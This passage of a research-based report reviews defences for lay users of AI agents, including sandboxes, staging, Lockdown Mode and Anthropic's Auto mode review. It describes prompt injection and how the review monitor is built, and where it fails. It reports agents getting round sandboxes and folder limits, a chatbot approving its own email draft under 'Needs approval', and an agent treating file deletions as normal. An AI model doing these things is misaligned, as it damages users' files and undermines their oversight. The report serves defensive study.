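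*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, June 2026) provides a fuller guide. It explains seven risks and gives seven defences, which it also fits on a printable card. The table shows what a user has to do for each defence.

| Advice | How often the user has to act | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Run OpenClaw from a standard account, never an administrator's | Once, with a check after each upgrade | Knowing how to create an account |
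| Install plugins only from the official store, and scan them | At every installation | Judging whether a plugin asks for too much |
| Isolate web browsing, and distrust sensitive actions that follow a web page or message | Once for the isolation, then constantly | Knowing what the agent has just read |
| Back up files before large jobs, and require confirmation for risky actions | Before each job and at each prompt | An external drive or cloud storage, and attention |
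| Keep the keys to paid AI services out of chats | Once, then every few months | Setting "environment variables" |
| Pay for AI use in advance, without linking a credit card | At each payment, with a weekly check | Choosing a budget |
| Back up before updating, and wait three to five days unless the update fixes a security flaw | At every update | Reading release notes |

Paying in advance is probably the best advice in the guide, because the service stops when the money runs out, whether or not anyone is watching. A standard account also limits the damage even if the user never thinks about it again. Both measures would easily pass Herley's test.

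Other steps are too difficult for the intended readers. Zheng and colleagues write that their strategies need no specialised security knowledge, but they tell people to edit a "shell profile" and type a command after each upgrade, which few lay users can do. The advice to distrust sensitive actions after the agent has read a web page is easier to understand, but it requires the constant watching that Willison objected to.

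The advice on plugins is sensible but offers less protection than it seems. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that used three scanners to look for malicious skills among 67,453 submitted to OpenClaw's official store. More than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. A clean result from a single scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. The guide also comes with a skill that changes the security settings automatically. This could spare people the hardest steps, but they have to download it from the researchers' website, which breaks the guide's rule about using only the official store.

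Zheng and colleagues have not tested whether people follow the guide or whether it makes them safer, and they leave user studies to future work. Based on evidence from phishing training, most people would probably spend a minute or less on it. A much shorter version, with only the steps people need to take once, might help more.

### Which findings probably apply to agents

People almost certainly become habituated to agents' approval requests too, because habituation comes from repetition and an agent may ask for approval all day. Testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits this pattern. Polymorphic prompts, which vary in appearance, might slow the decline, but none of the agent studies described so far tested them. The phone study lasted only three weeks, while people may use an agent for years.

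The success of warnings about malicious sites is less likely to carry over to agents. Those warnings relied on a list of known bad pages with very few mistakes, and nobody can list every sentence that might mislead an agent. Accuracy alone also isn't enough, since people missed three quarters of the problems in HAT-Lab even though its interrupting alerts were never false alarms. Someone warned about a dangerous page can leave, but someone alerted about an agent's work often has to find out what is wrong with it.

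The layout effect that Felt and colleagues found probably applies to AI agents' prompts too, since it hardly depended on people understanding the threat. A bright "Don't send" button would very likely lead people to refuse more often. A test would need to include plenty of harmless requests to show whether people were refusing the right ones.

No comparable trial has tested training people to supervise an agent. Such training may work even less well than phishing training, because people have read email for decades but have seen very little of what agents normally do. A reminder just before a risky task could be more useful than a course, if the finding about reminders holds outside the office.

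Warnings at the link are the hardest to transfer to agents. They work because a person has to move her mouse to the link and click. An agent follows the link itself, so the warning may appear on a page that nobody is looking at. For the woman with the invoice, the closest equivalent would be a warning next to the attachment in the agent's draft, with a short wait before she could press "Send", though she would see it only if the agent showed her the draft first.

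## What do defaults and limits achieve that warnings do not?

A warning beside an attachment helps only people who read it. A default also applies to people who never open the settings, and a limit holds even when nobody checks the draft. Most of the evidence on agents is recent and comes from programmers or from tests without users, but Microsoft Office is an older case that involved ordinary computer users.

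### The button that Microsoft removed

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals used to email documents containing malicious macros, along with a story about why the recipient had to enable them. Office showed a warning, but one click on the warning's "Enable content" button ran the macro.

In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that enabled macros in Office files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to downloads and email attachments. When someone opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office blocks them and offers only a "Learn More" button. To run them, the user must find the file's Properties dialog and tick "Unblock". The change covers only Office on Windows, and it exempts folders and publishers already marked as trusted on the computer. Windows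 Central's *These 5 Microsoft Office apps will now have internet macros blocked* reported that Microsoft expected the change to protect home users as well as companies.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint counted two kinds of macro. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using one kind, VBA, fell from just under 70 in the first month to about 21 in the last.

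Microsoft announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021 and on VBA macros in February 2022. By its own schedule, the general release of the VBA block began on 27 July, after Proofpoint's count had ended, so most people probably still had the button while attacks were declining. The 66% drop therefore mainly reflects criminals preparing for the change and doesn't measure how many people the block protected. Proofpoint also counted campaigns rather than victims, and a single large criminal group could shift a month's total. Still, Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes the change in attackers' methods largely to Microsoft's decision, and the timing is consistent with that.

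Campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175% over the same months. Containers helped attackers because Windows labelled the container but not the document inside it. By 2025, attackers had widely adopted "ClickFix", a trick that persuades people to run malicious code themselves, according to Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025).

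The block also inconvenienced people who relied on macros. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reported that Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022 after some clients complained, then reinstated it after security experts criticized the withdrawal.

Office had warned people about macros for years. The new default also protected people who ignored the warning or clicked without thinking. It doesn't protect an agent's user from prompt injection, though, because a sentence planted in a file contains no code to block.

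### Limits on folders

An agent can't damage or leak a file it can't reach. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in their collection harmed something outside the agent's project folder. Reliably confining the agent to that folder could have prevented many of these, but it would not have helped in the majority of cases, where the harm stayed inside the folder.

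Many folder limits are also easy to get around. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that their rules for files outside the project ranged from allowing everything to refusing everything. But the rules applied only to the agents' own file tools. Most agents can also run commands, and a command can open a file that the file tool has refused. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 misuse reports.

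The operating system can enforce a limit more effectively, because every program has to go through it to reach a file. Alpert (2025), a programmer who uses such agents, argues that desktop systems were not designed for strong boundaries between programs. They have some protections, such as requiring permission to record the screen, but users have to switch most of these off to let an agent operate the computer. The separate agent account in Microsoft's Windows preview was a step towards a real boundary, but it could still reach the folders where many people keep the files that matter most to them.

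A narrow limit makes the agent less useful. If the woman with the Downloads folder shares only the roofer's invoice and disconnects her email, her bank statement is safe, but the agent can't find his original message or answer it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a sealed environment that restricts what any of the agent's commands can reach. This closes the gap in the file rules, but it also blocks legitimate work that needs something outside it. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was either too strict for the job or left the wrong things exposed.

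Companies have responded by making sandboxes easy to leave. Of the six coding agents Zhong and colleagues compared, three had a sandbox that users had to switch on, one had none, and two had one on by default but offered to rerun a failed command outside it. In their tests, OpenAI's Codex repeatedly hit a sandbox restriction and then asked the user to approve running the command without the sandbox. This left the user with the protection of an ordinary permission prompt, which showed the command but not that it would delete files.

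Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Lay users are unlikely to do this, so they benefit most from a sandbox the company has already set up, like the one Willison found in Claude Cowork. Even there, the agent can ruin whatever the user has shared with it.

### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

Another approach is to disable the features that could leak data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode switches off Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. It also limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so an attacker can't extract data by having ChatGPT visit a web address that contains it.

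Ordinary software enforces these restrictions, so they apply even if the model follows a planted instruction. Such an instruction could still distort a summary, because the model reads the text. The announcement gives no figures on how many attacks the mode stops.

OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and intends it for people at higher risk, such as executives. Few others would want it because, although it would keep the woman's bank statement from leaving through a connector, it would also keep ChatGPT from answering the roofer. It suits someone who wants to discuss a sensitive document and doesn't need the agent to do anything with it.

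The "Elevated Risk" labels appear beside settings that add risk, such as internet access for Codex, and explain what will change and when the setting is appropriate, but they don't restrict anything. People see the label when they change a setting instead of fifty times a day, which should slow habituation. But they usually go to that setting because they want the feature, like the Android users who had made up their minds about an app before its permission request appeared. OpenAI's announcement reports no test of whether the labels change anyone's decision.

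### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, stages an agent's changes, which means it holds them back without the agent having to work differently. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, while the original files stay as they were. The agent can't accept its own changes. At the end, the user gets a list of the files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or rejects the result.

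YoloFS also records the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what the command did, so the agent can restore an earlier state if something looks wrong. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file in a protected location. The user can save the answer as a rule for that location, and the rule then applies to every command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of those three, the command deleted the original source files after copying them elsewhere.

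Zhong and colleagues count all 11 cases as successes because the changes in the last three were still waiting for the user's decision. Those three should count only if the user would have rejected the changes. The study can't show this because no people took part, and the agent's explanation that everything was normal would hardly have helped a user decide. In HAT-Lab, people missed most of the problems even when an alert interrupted them. The eight self-corrections are stronger evidence because they didn't depend on anyone paying attention, though the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

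YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). A program stood in for the user and always chose to allow the action and not be asked again. Codex also averaged 0.4, so staging isn't the only way to reduce interruptions.

For sorting a Downloads folder, staging seems close to ideal. The woman could look through the new arrangement and reject it if her tax records had vanished. But YoloFS currently runs only on Linux and works through typed commands, so she would need a simpler version. Staging file changes also can't undo a sent email. And she might accept a list of 300 moved files without reading it. Nobody has tested how carefully lay users review such lists.

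### How automated review works

Anthropic's version of automated review, Auto mode, began in Claude Code. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it works like this:

1. The agent opens a file or web page. Before the text reaches the main model, a separate program checks it for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning and passes the text on.
2. The main model proposes an action. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do those that a narrow rule of the user's allows. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost anything.
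3. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead without further review.
4. A second model reviews everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the second model looks again, this time reasoning through the case, and may allow the action after all.
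6. If it still blocks the action, the main model learns why and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The second model doesn't receive the agent's explanations because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive file contents either, so an instruction planted in a file can't reach it directly. But this leaves it short of information. If Cowork's review works the same way, the second model would receive the woman's request for a reply to the roofer and the agent's proposal to send him "scan_0041.pdf". The file name wouldn't show that the file is her bank statement.

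The two looks in steps 4 and 5 trade safety for convenience. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning that it could overwrite the history of those changes. Lay users' requests are often just as vague, and "sort out my Downloads folder" could be read as permission to delete many files.

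Step 3 also suits lay users less well. Anthropic allows changes inside the project because programmers can inspect them with version control, which a Downloads folder doesn't have. Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file, but overwriting one can destroy its contents just as thoroughly.

Anthropic has since strengthened the review. Auto mode now has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending private data to an outside service, and a user who wants one has to leave the mode or do it herself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the system with artificial cases. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that the review missed fell from 12% to 7% after the company made changes. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting the system to known attacks.

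The review takes a little time and computing power, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the review might block harmless actions. Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and took this as evidence that the review was effective, but false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the review wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

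### The flagged sessions and the new default

In a staged test, Auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers did. The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in Auto mode (2.4%).

The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The model that graded them rated, from 0 to 10, how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, about the level of deleting records from a company's working database. Manual sessions did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

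The users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The safety systems may also have flagged a different share of all sessions in each mode, which the published figures don't show. If they flagged Auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be equally common in both modes overall (6.3 divided by 2.4 is about 2.6). But the comparison may instead understate Auto mode's advantage, because Auto mode lets agents work for longer without stopping, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

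Anthropic made Auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and said that its safety data concern only Claude Code. Many lay users have therefore received a default that Anthropic tested mainly on programming. Auto mode is probably still better for them than a stream of prompts about commands they can't read, but how much better is unknown.

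### Hidden approvals and folders that stay open

A default that people don't know about can mislead them. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most offered either frequent prompts or a reviewing model over which users had little control. At least three times, they reproduced the behaviour in which the Claude chatbot approved an email draft by itself under the "Needs approval" setting. They found in a technical log that the action was marked as requiring no approval, and they reported the behaviour to Anthropic on 2 July. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users who wanted to approve every draft could not make the chatbot ask them each time.

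ChatGPT had a different inconsistency. Its ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which operated a browser on a remote computer, had no such settings and used Gmail without asking. Careful choices in chat mode therefore did not protect the same account in agent mode.

Claude Cowork's lasting folder permissions were also misleading, because a message suggested that permission to delete files would end with the task. Michael and Roesner found only two ways to withdraw a permission for good: using the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. They also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers, of which only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

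Michael and Roesner could not look inside these products, so their tests show what the agents did but not why. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork now describes the automated check, and "Always ask" lets users require a prompt. But a person who leaves a tool on "Needs approval" could still reasonably expect to be the one who approves. It is less clear whether Cowork now lets people revoke its access to a folder. Someone worried about this can make a new folder for each task and empty it afterwards, since lasting access to an empty folder does little harm.

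### Letting a model answer for the user

Most of these measures are the same for everybody, although people differ in what they want to share. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could answer Android permission requests according to each person's wishes. They recruited 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain and did not screen them for technical knowledge, so most were probably lay users. Each spent about eight minutes writing a short statement about privacy, then decided whether well-known apps should get access to things like contacts or location, for a total of 14,682 decisions.

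Without the statements, the six models tested agreed with the majority of users on 75% to 86% of the requests. They all allowed access that the app plainly needed, such as the camera for taking a picture. Six other requests had no good justification, and people refused these only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. A reviewing model can therefore be more or less careful than the people it serves, depending on which model a company picks.

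The statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual users only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4%. Agreement rose by 55 percentage points for one person and fell by 33 for another. The statements also doubled the rate at which Mistral Medium 3, the other model the researchers personalised, allowed unjustified requests that the user had refused, from 4.4% to 8.8%. As with Wu and colleagues' prediction model, following people's preferences sometimes meant sharing too much.

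In 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, people accepted its decision 49% of the time after reading its reasons. They accepted 60% of decisions that were stricter than their own and 27% of those that were more permissive. The 27% figure is a reason for caution, and Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* points out that a persuasive explanation can lead people to support an unsafe choice. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that no app would try to trick the model, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent that reads strangers' files.

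*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of sharing permission decisions between a user and an agent, testing each in three scenarios with three simulated users. No design was always best. The user's input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort, but designs also had to allow for users who get tired of answering. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

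Simulated users can show that a design would work if people gave sensible answers, but not whether real people would give such answers. Yan's experiment with lay users is a useful check, because people who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than those who approved each action.

The table sets out what researchers and companies have tested so far, and on whom.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or gap | Tested with lay users? |
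|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking macros in downloaded files | Macro attacks fell by about 66%, mostly before the general release | Attackers moved to other file types, and some customers lost macros they needed | Not in an experiment, though it reached ordinary Office users |
| Folder limits | 42% of recorded harm occurred outside the project folder | Commands can bypass some limits, and the agent can do less | No |
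| Sandboxes | Poor fit in 41 of 290 misuse reports | They block legitimate work, and users can often leave them with a click | No |
| Lockdown Mode | No published results | Switches off most of what makes an agent useful | No |
| "Elevated Risk" labels | No published results | Depend on people reading them | No |
| Staging with undo | The agent reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks | Can't recall an email or a leak | No, a program played the user |
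| Automated review | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions, against 6.3% with manual approval | Can mistake a loose request for consent | Only a simpler version, in Yan's experiment |
| A model answering phone permission requests | Agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of requests | May copy people's habit of sharing too much | Probably, but with imagined requests |
| The six designs in Janus | No single design was best | Results depend on how the simulated users behave | No, the users were simulated |
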